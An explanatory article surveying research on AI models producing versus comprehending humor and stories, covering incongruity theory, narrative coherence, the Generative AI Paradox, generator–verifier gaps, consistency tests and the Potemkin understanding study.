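# Humor and Narrative Coherence as Tests of Whether AI Models Comprehend What They Produce

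## What is the difference between producing a joke or a story and comprehending it?

Computational research on humor and narrative asks how well programs write jokes and stories, and how much they grasp of the ones they read. Production means writing a joke, caption or story in answer to a prompt. Comprehension means whatever a person or program shows it has grasped about a text. Early programs could produce stories without comprehending them. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) identifies the oldest documented story generator as SAGA II, a 1960 program that assembled short Western plays, with no comprehension of them, by picking at random among branches its author had written in advance. Today's language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a passage, write fluent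 jokes and stories on almost any subject, but how much they comprehend of them is harder to determine.

An old pun will do as a test piece. Why do people become bakers? Because they knead the dough. A person or a model can face five tasks with it:

1. Write another joke of the same kind (production).
2. Say whether the text is a joke at all (detection).
3. State in words what makes it work (explanation). Here "knead" sounds like "need", and "dough" is both what bakers handle and slang for money.
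4. Choose the better of this joke and another (ranking). A rival might be: why do birds fly south in winter? It's too far to walk.
5. Name the fault in a failed version, precisely enough that someone can check or repair it (critique). "Because they knead the pastry" fails because nobody calls money pastry.

Skill at one of these tasks guarantees little about skill at another. Early pun generators such as JAPE filled fixed templates using databases of word meanings and pronunciations, according to *Who's Laughing Now?* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025). That procedure cannot determine whether a text someone else wrote is a joke. A detector may have learned only that short "why do" questions followed by "because" tend to be jokes, in which case it will accept the pastry version as readily as the real one. Loakman and colleagues rate explanation as the stronger test because a program is very unlikely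 to produce a coherent analysis of a joke by accident. But someone who can explain both the baker joke and the bird joke may have no idea which one a given audience will prefer. Many people would choose "dough" over "pastry" without being able to say why, or could fix the pastry version without being able to invent a pun themselves.

### What comprehending a joke involves

Most researchers describe joke comprehension in terms of incongruity and resolution, and they most often cite the model that the psychologist Jerry Suls published in 1972. In this model, a listener forms an expectation from the set-up, and the punchline breaks it. The listener then searches for a rule that makes the punchline follow from the set-up. A listener who finds one gets the joke and laughs, while one who doesn't is left puzzled. In one of Suls's examples, a man on trial for armed robbery hears the jury acquit him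 and asks whether this means he can keep the money. The question makes no sense coming from an innocent man, but it does once the listener realizes that he committed the robbery.

Ritchie (1999), in *Developing the Incongruity-Resolution Theory*, distinguished this model from a related one, which he called surprise disambiguation. In a joke of that type, the set-up has two readings, one so obvious that the listener misses the other, and the punchline clashes with the obvious reading and fits the hidden one. His example is the joke about the birds. Most people hear a question about why birds go south, but the answer fits only a question about why they fly there. The robber's joke has no such ambiguous phrase, so the listener has to resolve it with knowledge about courts and robbers. Some jokes need knowledge from far outside the text. Loakman and colleagues discuss one in which a wife solves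 a series of crossword clues, and her answers, read aloud in a row, form the title of a Rick Astley song that people on the internet trick each other into playing. A reader who doesn't know the prank won't get the joke, even if they understand every word.

The account is less precise than it looks. Suls supposed that listeners expect the acquitted man to ask whether he can go. Ritchie objected that nothing shows they predict this rather than, say, a thank-you, or that the humor depends on that prediction. He also found that writers use "incongruity" for a clash between the punchline and the obvious reading, for a contrast between the two readings, and for the absurdity of the hidden one. Published analyses also disagree about a joke in which a cookie cries because its mother has been "a wafer" (away for) so long. The psychologist Thomas Shultz held that listeners first take "wafer" as a kind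 of cookie, find the answer incongruous, and resolve it by hearing "away for". Two critics replied, citing an informal study, that most people hear "away for" first. Another pair counted three incongruities, including the fact that a cookie has a mother. Anyone who wants to mark a model's explanation right or wrong has to decide beforehand what a complete explanation contains, which is easy for the "dough" joke but which experts have not settled for the cookie joke.

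Linguists have tried to define jokes more precisely. Victor Raskin proposed in 1985 that a joke is a text compatible with two opposed scripts, a script being a bundle of knowledge about a typical situation, such as baking or earning a living. In 1991 he and Salvatore Attardo expanded this into the General Theory of Verbal Humor, which describes any joke by six features. These are the opposed scripts (in the baker joke, baking and earning), the logical mechanism that joins them (a similar sound plus a double meaning), the situation (people choosing a trade), the target (none), the narrative form (a riddle) and the exact wording. The pastry version changes one word, which removes the earning script. The theory is therefore useful as a checklist for explanations and critiques, but it explains less well why anybody laughs. Ritchie complained that Raskin gave little detail on how the opposition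 works, and pointed out that the two readings of the bird joke don't obviously contrast.

There is better evidence for the split between noticing a surprise and resolving it. In *Surprise And Coherence*, Brownell, Michel and colleagues (1982) read unfinished jokes to healthy people and patients with damage to the right half of the brain, and asked them to choose the punchline from four endings. In one joke, a neighbor who is always borrowing things asks Mr. Smith whether he will be using his lawnmower that afternoon, and Smith warily says yes. In the correct ending, the neighbor replies that Smith won't be needing his golf clubs, then, and that the neighbor will borrow those. Another ending, that the grass is greener on the other side, is surprising but unconnected to the story. The other two follow sensibly but aren't surprising, such as the neighbor asking to use the mower afterwards.

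The patients chose correctly .60 of the time and the healthy listeners .81, both well above the .25 expected from guessing. In half of their errors, the patients chose the surprising but unconnected ending, compared with .18 of the healthy listeners' errors. These patients knew that a joke has to end in a surprise and could recognize one, but could not connect it to the story. Brownell and colleagues had no comparison group with left-sided damage, because such damage often impairs language itself, so they could not tell whether the problem was specific to right-sided damage. A later experiment by Bihrle and colleagues included such a group. Coulson and Kutas report in *Frame-shifting* that the patients with left-sided damage made the opposite mistake and chose the sensible, unsurprising endings.

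Healthy adults can miss jokes too. Coulson and Kutas had 28 of them read sentences whose last word either turned the sentence into a joke or was equally unexpected without being funny. In one joke, an accountant saves his client time, and last spring he saved him ten years. The readers then answered true-or-false questions. After the ordinary sentences, all but one reader scored at least 83%. After the jokes, the better half averaged 83% and the weaker half 64%. Guessing gets half of true-or-false questions right on average, so a reader who knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest has an expected score of *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. A score of 64% therefore corresponds to knowing 28% of the answers, and 83% to knowing 66%. Reading well and getting jokes are evidently separate skills. The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that Suls's steps happen strictly in order, since signs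 of surprise and of reinterpretation overlapped in time in the brain recordings.

### What makes a story coherent

A joke is a very short story, and a longer story demands similar work. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2026) defines coherence as all the parts of a story contributing to a unified whole. Testing for coherence requires breaking this definition into parts. Here is a three-sentence example: "Mara sells her only car to pay for her brother's operation. The operation goes well. The next morning she drives to the hospital to visit him."

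Something is off in the story because the facts a story establishes have to stay true until some event changes them. A reader notices the problem only by knowing that people who sell their only car no longer have one to drive. The reader also has to consider explanations that would resolve it, such as Mara having borrowed a car. If the last sentence had her driving the car she sold, without mentioning that she got it back, no charitable reading would help. The story would then contain a continuity error, a statement that contradicts what the rest of the story establishes.

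Causal links can fail even when no facts contradict each other. If a stranger turns up and pays the surgeon, the sale no longer leads to anything, and nothing earlier in the story explains the ending. Critics call this a deus ex machina, and Wagner and colleagues treat it as a typical failure of detective stories, where the solution has to come from the investigation. Motives also have to fit actions. If Mara has spent six chapters refusing to speak to her brother, the sale needs a reason that the reader can find or at least believe. In TALE-SPIN, an early story program from 1977, simulated characters made plans to satisfy goals such as hunger or friendship, so every action had a motive by construction.

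A story may tell its events out of order. Narrative theorists distinguish the chronological sequence of events, which Liu and colleagues call the fabula, from the discourse, which is how the story tells them. A story that opens with Mara at the wheel and then goes back to the sale may be consistent, but the reader has to work out the order of events before deciding whether any of them conflict.

A story or joke that is only coherent is dull. Wagner and colleagues modeled how coherence relates to surprise in whodunits. In their model, a reader assigns each suspect a probability of being the culprit. The reader's ignorance at a given point is the cross-entropy between those probabilities and the ones held by an ideal reader who knows everything about how such stories come about. When the ideal reader is certain of the culprit, the formula reduces to −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the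 ordinary reader gives to the true culprit. With four suspects and no clues, *p* is 1/4 and the ignorance is 2 bits. Clues that lead the reader to the truth bring it close to 0, while false trails that lower *p* to 1/16 raise it to 4 bits, more than with no clues at all. Revealing the culprit at that point produces what they call a strong surprise. They measure coherence by how much the clues reduce the ignorance of a brilliant reader, meaning one who draws every inference the clues permit.

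The same page cannot give one reader both 4 bits of surprise and almost none, so surprise and coherence trade off for any single reader. This is their central result. A good mystery avoids the trade-off by having the reader go through the story in two states of mind, first without the solution and then in hindsight. In Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926), the narrator is the murderer, and his own narration contains evidence against him that a trusting reader passes over and later finds obvious. Suls's listener makes the same shift within a few seconds on hearing the joke about the acquitted robber.

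### Answers that anyone can check and answers that depend on an audience

The pun about the bakers depends on the words "knead" and "dough", which anyone can confirm with a dictionary. "Knead" is a heterographic pun, which plays on two words that sound alike, and "dough" is a homographic pun, which plays on two meanings of one word. In an international competition in 2017, programs had to match punning words to the right dictionary senses, and the organizers could score the answers automatically. Stories also raise questions whose answers can be checked. If Mara has sold the car in one sentence and is driving it in another, a reader can point to both sentences.

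There is no single correct answer to which joke is funnier, because it depends on who is listening. The usual substitute is a count of votes or an average of ratings. These judgments aren't arbitrary, since a group of similar people can have fairly stable taste, though another group's may differ. In *Do I amuse you?*, Moran, Rain and colleagues (2014) had four judges independently rate the funniness of amateur cartoon captions, and the agreement among them was .83, where 1 is perfect.

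Votes also reflect factors unrelated to taste. Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, collected replies from two Japanese websites for oogiri, a comedy game in which players answer a prompt with a funny line. On one site, Bokete, users see other people's replies and the running vote counts while they vote, which can favor replies that are early or already popular. The other, Oogiri-Chaya, hides both. A model may therefore fail to predict the winners on Bokete partly because it can't tell which replies were posted first.

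Detection, explanation and critique can each involve both testable claims and personal reactions. Readers can check whether a text contains a pun, but not whether it is funny enough to count as a joke. Others can test a critic's objection that "pastry" breaks the double meaning, while a critic who finds the use of bakers stale is reporting a reaction, possibly a widespread one. When two experiments on models produce conflicting results, it helps to check first whether the experimenters asked for testable claims or reactions.

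### What psychologists have found in people

Children usually comprehend before they produce, and the gap is large for words. At 16 months, infants understand a median of 169 words and say 40, according to *The developmental genetic architecture of vocabulary skills*. *Moderating Effects of Early Pointing on Developmental Trajectories of Word Comprehension* describes a smaller sample in which 15-month-olds understood about 51% of a standard word list and said about 6% of it.

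Children also appreciate humor before they produce it. *The Early Humor Survey (EHS)* (Hoicka, Soy Telli and colleagues, 2021) estimates from parents' reports that half of children appreciate some kind of humor by the age of 2 months and half produce it by 11 months. Puns come last of the survey's twenty kinds of humor, and fewer than a quarter of children appreciate them by 47 months. Parents tend to overestimate their children, and when the researchers compared the survey with a laboratory test of 84 children, the results were no longer correlated after controlling for age. The survey is therefore more reliable for the order in which these abilities appear than for any one child's abilities. Laughing at peekaboo also takes much less comprehension than getting the joke about the bakers.

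In adults, psychologists also distinguish comprehending a joke from appreciating it, or being amused by it. A person can comprehend a joke perfectly without finding it funny. Psychologists measure appreciation by asking people to rate how funny something is. In a review of earlier work, Moran and colleagues found that people who comprehend jokes better also tend to write funnier ones, and that comprehension is associated with appreciation. But appreciation and production showed no relation when researchers measured behavior instead of relying on self-reports. Some of this evidence is limited. One of the studies linking comprehension to production had 18 participants, and another used overlapping measures of the two.

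In their own, larger experiment, 159 adults each rated half of a set of 67 *New Yorker* cartoons with the original captions and wrote new captions for the other half. People who wrote funnier captions were less amused by the professional ones. The correlation was moderate (−.37), with either measure accounting for about 14% of the variation in the other. The number of usable captions a person wrote was almost unrelated to amusement (−.09).

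A simpler interpretation of this result is that people who can write good captions are harder to please. The experiment does not show that they are poor judges of humor, because someone who gives every cartoon a low mark may still rank the cartoons in the same order as everyone else.

The same numbers are relevant to the old observation that a good critic need not be a good writer. Participants gave the professional captions an average of 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and the four judges gave the participants' own captions 2.4. Different people rated the two sets, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the experience of comedy club audiences, where most people can recognize a good joke that they could not have written.

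In an experiment described in *The Neural Correlates of Humor Creativity*, amateurs and professional comedians wrote captions in a brain scanner and then rated them, and their ratings correlated with those of 81 outside raters. PsyPost's *Is humor inherited?* reports a study of twins, most of them over 60, whose opinions of how funny they were in general were only weakly related to the quality of the captions they wrote. The judges in that study were younger than the writers, which may have weakened the link. The two findings are compatible in any case, because a person can know which of their captions is best and still misjudge how funny they are in general.

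People normally understand puns before they can write good ones, so a good original pun is strong evidence that its writer understands puns. The Generative AI Paradox, a hypothesis from 2023, is that this inference fails for models.

### The machinery behind the models

A language model is a program that uses a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, to assign probabilities to the next word or fragment of a word in a text. Liu and colleagues reserve the term large language model (LLM) for models with more than a billion parameters. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text, adjusting the parameters so that the words that actually come next get higher probability. To write, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Loakman and colleagues see a conflict between training a model to favor probable continuations and writing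 jokes, which need improbable ones. The conflict is real but easy to overstate, because a pun is a fairly probable continuation of a riddle that begins "Why do people become bakers?"

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as jokes paired with good explanations. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task without example answers and receives a numerical reward for its attempt, and the training procedure makes highly rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate working before it answers, and developers generally use reinforcement learning to make that working useful.

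The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as with arithmetic or program code, and developers have concentrated their efforts there. Loakman and colleagues looked at the benchmarks that accompanied two model releases of 2025, Kimi K2 and Grok 4, and counted nine on science, mathematics, code or structured reasoning and one that touched on communication, through customer service. A pun's double meaning could in principle be rewarded automatically, but its funniness can't be, because that depends on an audience, and collecting people's reactions is slow and expensive.

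Researchers therefore use LLM judges, language models that score or compare texts in place of human raters and can process ten thousand jokes overnight. Sakabe and colleagues state that before anyone relies on such a judge to guide the development of humorous programs, someone must check whether it evaluates humor by the criteria people use. If it does not, and its scores serve as the reward in training, the model learns to write jokes that the judge scores highly but that people may not find funny.

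## How can the gap between producing and comprehending be measured?

Scores for writing jokes and scores for judging them aren't on the same scale, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure the gap. If a model writes an acceptable pun 60% of the time and picks the better of two puns 70% of the time, the higher score doesn't show that it judges better than it writes, because random guessing would pick the better pun half the time but would almost never write one. Researchers have avoided this problem by comparing a model with people who produce equally well, by comparing the draft a model picks with its own average draft, and by checking whether its later judgments match what it wrote. The same model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

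### Comparing a model with people

West, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed the hypothesis that gave their paper its name, and first circulated it in 2023. They held that people nearly always need a basic understanding of something before they can produce expert work of that kind. Developers train language models directly to reproduce text that looks expert, so a model might learn to write it without the understanding a person would need. The hypothesis holds for a task *t* if

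*g*(human, *t*) = *g*(model, *t*) ⟹ *u*(human, *t*) − *u*(model, *t*) > ε

where *g* measures production, *u* measures comprehension and ε is a margin large enough to matter. In words, a person who does the task as well as the model should comprehend clearly more than the model does. The formula compares production with production and comprehension with comprehension, so the two abilities don't need a common scale. It also leaves open how much models comprehend in absolute terms. A model could comprehend a great deal and still satisfy the inequality, provided that equally skilled people comprehend more.

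To measure production, West and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether each answer to a prompt was acceptable. They measured comprehension in two ways. In the selective test, the model does the same task as a multiple-choice question. In one item, a man called Austin has a rough day at work and goes to a bar for a drink, and the question is why he went. A model wrote a sensible answer about unwinding and escaping the stress. Given the choices of settling down, going to the bar and ordering a drink, it chose going to the bar. In the interrogative test, the model writes a text and then answers questions about it.

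The selective test compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the leading language models of 2023, on 13 datasets covering conversation, reading, summarization, common sense and logical inference, but not humor. On 10 of the 13, at least one model did better than people at producing answers but worse at choosing them, and on 7 of those, both models did. Across tasks, people's scores for choosing also tracked their scores for producing more closely than GPT-4's did.

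In a summarization task called XSUM, GPT-4's accuracy at picking the right summary of a document fell from 100% to 19% when West and colleagues made the wrong answers harder, while people's accuracy stayed high. The easy wrong answers were correct summaries of other documents. To create the hard ones, the researchers swapped up to two names or other entities in the source text for others from the same document, then had GPT-4 summarize the altered text. Guessing among five or fewer candidates would score at least 20%, so with a list of that length GPT-4 did no better than chance.

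Self-preference may be part of the explanation. People had written the correct summaries and GPT-4 had written the hard wrong ones, so a model that favors its own kind of prose would make this mistake. But self-preference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because West and colleagues made hard answers the same way for a dialogue task, and GPT-4's performance dropped much less there. They noticed that the models made the most mistakes on long texts.

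The human side of the comparison is weaker than the inequality suggests. The inequality requires measuring comprehension in the same people whose production matches the model's. West and colleagues took their human production scores from answers already in the datasets and their comprehension scores from crowd workers, so nobody was tested on both. They also admitted only the 130 workers who did best in a qualification round, and counted the majority vote of three workers as the human answer. If each worker is right 85% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. A gain of that size can't account for a fall to 19%, but it could account for some of the narrower differences.

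For the interrogative test, they assumed that people can answer simple questions about their own writing almost perfectly, but did not measure this baseline. They did measure how accurately people answered questions about the models' texts, and people did better than the models. This shows that the models were worse readers than careful people. It doesn't establish the hypothesis that they were worse readers than people who write equally well. The assumption about people is plausible for a paragraph that someone has just finished, but probably less so for a long novel, whose author may forget a character's eye color.

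Answers to questions about a story can also be hard to grade. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends build a house after years of saving money and sketching designs. Asked how many times one of them, Bob, had sketched the house, it answered once, which West and colleagues marked wrong because the sketching had gone on for years. Asked whether the plumbing came before or after the walls and roof, it answered after, which they also marked wrong because builders normally put pipes inside the walls. But the story mentions the walls and roof before the plumbing, so a reader could defend GPT-4's answer. West and colleagues chose this small set of questions because GPT-4 had failed them, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often it failed.

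An appendix to the 2023 version of *The Generative AI Paradox* reports the opposite result on one kind of task. The researchers asked GPT-4 for text under precise constraints, such as a ten-word sentence whose third word is "soft", seventh "beach" and tenth "math". GPT-4 was often better at checking whether its sentence met such a constraint than at meeting it.

### Comparing the chosen draft with the average draft

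The claim that models judge better than they produce usually rests on the generator–verifier gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined it for any pair of models, one that writes and one that chooses. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, stated it for a single model that does both:

generator–verifier gap = *V*(*N*) − *G*

The gap is *V*(*N*) − *G*, where *G* is the expected quality of a single draft and *V*(*N*) is the expected quality of the draft the model picks from *N* of its own. To estimate it, researchers have the model write *N* drafts for each prompt without seeing its earlier ones. The model then compares every pair, which takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 comparisons, or six for four drafts, and picks the draft that wins most often. An outside grader scores the drafts' quality, and the researchers average the gap over many prompts. A model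 that picks at random has an average gap of zero, and one that prefers its worse drafts has a negative gap. Motwani and colleagues found a positive gap in two small models writing short fiction, with GPT-5.2 as the outside grader.

The gap depends on the writer as well as the judge. When Song and colleagues paired different models, the gap grew as the judge became more capable and shrank as the writer did. A small gap can therefore mean a poor judge or a good writer. A model that answers correctly 99% of the time can't gain more than one percentage point by choosing among its answers, however good its judgment, and its few errors are likely to be subtle. Song and colleagues corrected for this with a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the difference between the average draft's score and the highest possible score. This doesn't correct for a lack of variety. If a model writes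 the same joke four times, its gap is zero even if it comprehends the joke perfectly, because all the drafts are the same.

A positive gap can also arise with very little comprehension. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each mathematics problem many times and took its most common final answer. This usually beats a single attempt, but it only requires counting. Jokes and stories don't have final answers to count, so a model has to compare the drafts themselves. Even then, a crude rule such as choosing the longest draft could beat a single attempt if longer drafts happen to be better.

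### How both claims can be true of the same model

Suppose a model writes four drafts of a joke, and a panel of readers scores them 40, 50, 60 and 70 out of 100, for an average of 55. The model picks the 60-point draft, which is five points above the average, so its generator–verifier gap is positive. A person whose own drafts also average 55 looks at the same four and picks the 70-point draft. The person and the model produce equally well, but the person's choice is ten points better. If ε is five points, the paradox also holds.

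| Draft the model picks | Gain over its average draft | Shortfall against the person |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | +15 | 0 |
| 60 | +5 | 10 |
| 50 | −5 | 20 |
| 40 | −15 | 30 |

The last two columns always add up to 15, which is what the person gains by choosing. This isn't a coincidence. If *g* is the average they share, and *u* is the score of the draft that each of them picks, then

*u*(human) − *u*(model) = [*u*(human) − *g*] − [*u*(model) − *g*]

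Under this measure of comprehension, the paradox is that a model gains less by choosing than an equally good human writer does. The claim that models judge better than they produce requires only that a model gain something. Both are true whenever the model's gain is above zero but more than ε below the person's. They conflict only if someone misreads "models comprehend less than people who produce equally well" as "models comprehend less than they produce".

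The identity doesn't carry over directly to the 2023 results, because West and colleagues scored comprehension by the percentage of correct choices rather than the quality of the chosen draft. A single choice is also weak evidence, since a random pick from the four drafts would land on the 60 or the 70 half the time. An experiment therefore needs many prompts for the average gain to be meaningful.

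### Checking a model's judgments against its own writing

Unlike both of these measures, a consistency test doesn't need anybody to score the drafts or answers, because it only compares two outputs of the same model. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) introduces its version with an example from September 2023. ChatGPT gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, but when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 was true or false, it answered false.

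Li and colleagues randomized which answer counts as consistent, so that a model can't score perfectly by approving everything it produces. In one design, the model is randomly assigned to rewrite a sentence to be more humorous or less humorous. It then answers true or false to the claim that the rewrite is more humorous than the original. The model is consistent if it answers true after being told to add humor, or false after being told to reduce it. A model that always answers true is therefore consistent only half the time. In another design, the model is given the original and the rewrite in random order and picks the more humorous one.

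In tests from June 2023, GPT-4 was consistent in 75.8% of cases across five kinds of task and GPT-3.5 in 79.1%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4's scores varied widely by task, with 94.3% on rewriting sentences in a requested style and 62% on altering a sum so that it gave a new result. The high score for style is weak evidence about humor. In one example, the original sentence says that the economy is bad, and the rewrite says it is so bad that you could light a fire with a dollar bill. Only the rewrite is meant to be funny, so a model can choose correctly without judging how funny it is.

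Developers can also train models directly for consistency. Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-30B further on only the cases in which its judgments agreed with its answers. Its consistency rose from 60% to over 90%. Its answers and judgments also became more accurate, even though the training did not indicate which were correct. A later model that scores well on a consistency test may still owe part of its score to such training.

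### The Potemkin study

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to concepts, including literary techniques such as paradox, analogy and slant rhyme. The title refers to Potemkin villages, facades that give the illusion of something behind them. In the paper's main example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then fills a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that doesn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly answers that the word doesn't rhyme.

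They began by noting that exams work for people because people's mistakes are consistent. Someone who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. They defined an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each text 1 (a correct use of the concept) or 0 (not), and *f*\* as the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation matching *f*\* on all of them matches it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it matches *f*\* on the keystone but not everywhere else. In that case, an exam that works for people fails for the model, because the model can be wrong in ways that people aren't.

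As the keystone, Mancoridis and colleagues used the definition of the concept. They had seven models define 32 concepts, 12 of them literary techniques, 9 from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined 94.2% of them correctly. For each concept a model had defined correctly, it then had to do three things:

- say whether a given text was an example of the concept (classification)
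- write a new example under extra constraints (generation)
- change or complete a text so that it became an example, or stopped being one (editing)

The failure rates were .55 for classification and .40 for each of the other two. The models misclassified about 28% of the examples. Because guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right, the researchers doubled the error rate for classification so that 1 would be the level of pure guessing.

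The doubled rate corrects for guessing, as with the readers of the accountant joke, and so estimates the share of answers that a model doesn't know. The rates for generation and editing didn't need this correction, because a model is very unlikely to write a correct sonnet by guessing.

Mancoridis and colleagues then tested the models, along with two others, for what they called incoherence. Each model wrote five examples and five deliberate non-examples of every concept, then judged in a separate query whether each text was an example. The researchers doubled the share of judgments that contradicted the original instruction here too, so 0 means complete consistency and 1 means guessing. Scores ranged from .03 for GPT-o3-mini to .64 for GPT-4o, which contradicted itself on 32% of its own texts. The average score was .22, equivalent to contradictions on 11% of texts.

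The following table gives Mancoridis and colleagues' results for literary techniques alone, with the doubled figures halved so that every entry is a percentage of failures.

| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing | Contradicts its own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25% | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| Claude-3.5 | 24% | 42% | 33% | 22% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 31% | 17% | 25% | 6% |
| Llama-3.3 | 32% | 64% | 27% | 16% |
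| DeepSeek-V3 | 28% | 25% | 25% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 42% | 58% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 67% | 44% | 8% |

Each entry for generation and editing is based on at most 12 answers, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, so most differences between neighboring models could easily be due to chance. The gap between DeepSeek-R1's consistency and its editing performance is large enough to take seriously. This reasoning model almost never contradicted its own examples but failed more than half of the editing tasks, so consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. A model that wrongly classifies "Because they knead the pastry" as a good pun is still consistent if it wrote the line as an example of one. The score also doesn't show where a contradiction comes from. If a model is asked for something that is not a slant rhyme and writes one by accident, correctly classifying it afterwards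 counts as a contradiction.

### Objections to the Potemkin study

In *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objected first to the idea of a keystone. Students memorize definitions and pass exams without being able to apply what they learned, so a correct definition doesn't prove that a person understands either. Mancoridis and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They simulated stricter keystones that required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and found that models that passed were only modestly more reliable on ten further questions. This answers the objection that a definition alone is too easy a test for models, but it doesn't show that people who pass the test would do better.

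The critic's more serious complaint is that the study has no human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues also anticipated this complaint, and answered it with a selection of mistakes that they thought no person who understood the concept would make. But selected mistakes can't establish a rate. Some of the concepts are obscure, such as accismus, a feigned refusal of something one wants, and many people who had just learned the definition would probably fail to recognize an example. For literary techniques, the generation task also set a theme, a formal rule and a required word, so a model might have to write a paradox about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity". A person could understand paradox and still struggle with that. The critic guessed that people would fail less than 20 to 30% of the time, which is plausible, but the study didn't measure it.

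The critic also suspected that the doubling was meant to make the numbers look bigger, and recalculated the overall failure rates as 28%, 20% and 20%. The correct figures are 28%, 40% and 40%, because only the classification rates had been doubled. The generation rates were not, since two models have a generation failure rate of exactly 1 in game theory with a standard error of zero, which can only happen if they failed every time.

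The critic liked the incoherence test and noticed that reasoning models did well on it. GPT-o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, scored .03 and .04, where lower is better, against .64 for GPT-4o and .13 for DeepSeek-V3. But both reasoning models did worse than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on another of the study's tests, which aimed to put a lower bound on misunderstanding. After answering an exam question correctly, a model wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded both its answers and deliberately faulty versions of them. The average score was .62, which is twice the share of wrong grades (31%). GPT-o3-mini scored .66 and GPT-4o .46.

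The researchers call this a lower bound because a model may also approve a wrong answer of its own, and the score doesn't count that misunderstanding. They count every rejection of its own answer as a misunderstanding, even when the answer was correct, since a model that understood the concept would have accepted it. In one of their examples, Claude wrote a question about two people, where the first person's father's grandfather was the brother of the second person's mother's grandfather. Claude correctly answered that they are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. But someone can know what a cousin is and still lose count of the generations, so some of these failures may be slips in reasoning rather than misunderstandings of the concept.

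### Guessing, difficulty and the grader

Doubling an error rate works only when half of the correct answers are yes. For other cases, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, subtract a baseline from the judge's accuracy. The baseline is the accuracy of always giving the likelier verdict, which is max(α, 1 − α) if a share α of the candidates is wrong. Suppose that one story in ten contains a continuity error. A judge that approves every story is right 90% of the time, so a model with 92% accuracy is two percentage points above the baseline. If half of the stories contained an error, the same accuracy would be 42 points above the baseline.

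A model's score depends on how hard the wrong answers are to reject, and no formula can correct for this. Davidson and colleagues point out that it is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London". In the joke about the bakers, the ending "because they like bread" is easy to reject, but rejecting "because they knead the pastry" requires noticing that the second pun is missing. An experimenter can make a model look like a good or a poor judge by choosing easy or hard endings, as GPT-4's fall from 100% to 19% showed. Comparing the model with people helps, because both judge the same endings.

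Another solution is to score production and judgment on the same texts, as *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) does. A model writes several candidate answers. Its production score is the expected score of a random pick among them, and its discrimination score is the score of the model's own pick. Both use the same scoring and have the same chance level. Subtracting the production score from the discrimination score gives the generator–verifier gap under another name. The hypothesis in the title is that this difference is zero or less. The researchers treated it as the null hypothesis, so a model whose results don't reject it might still have a small positive gap that the experiment was too small to detect.

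Equal texts don't help if the grader is wrong. Random errors are fairly harmless in the generator–verifier gap because they average out over many prompts, but errors that the grader and the model share can bias it. In the earlier example of four drafts that readers scored 40, 50, 60 and 70, suppose the 50-point draft is the most ornate. A grader that overrates ornate prose gives it 75 and agrees with the readers on the rest, so its average is 61.25. If the model also overrates ornate prose and picks that draft, the measured gap is +13.75, while the gap by the readers' scores is −5. An LLM judge trained on much the same text as the model it grades could easily share its biases, so a gap measured this way needs a check against human readers.

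Davidson and colleagues distinguish gaps for facts, computation and aesthetic quality, and note that aesthetic quality is hard to measure objectively. They tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 only on facts, and found some that the models could verify but not produce. The newest models in the Potemkin study date from early 2025, and those in the original test of the paradox date from 2023, so the failure rates in both describe models that developers have since replaced.

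## Can models explain why a joke is funny?

In early 2023, ChatGPT could explain nearly every joke it told, but it told very few different ones. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, repeatedly asked it for a joke, using ten different wordings, and received 1,008 jokes. More than 90% were the same 25 jokes with small changes in wording, and four of these made up half of the total. The most frequent was about a scarecrow that won an award for being outstanding in his field. All 25 can be found with an ordinary internet search, so ChatGPT had almost certainly memorized them.

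The researchers then asked ChatGPT to explain why each of the 25 jokes was funny, and judged 23 of the explanations valid. One valid explanation was that a sad math book has "problems" in two senses. One of the failures was for a joke about a chicken that crosses a playground to get to the other slide. The joke replaces "side" in the riddle about the chicken crossing the road with "slide", but ChatGPT's explanation was that it plays on playground slides and the slide in baseball.

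The marking was generous, since at least one of the 23 explanations accepted as correct missed the joke. The joke was "Why did the tomato turn red? Because it saw the salad dressing." The tomato blushes because it has caught the salad getting dressed. ChatGPT noticed that "dressing" has two meanings, but it took the second to be looking nice and concluded that the tomato blushed at a nice-looking salad.

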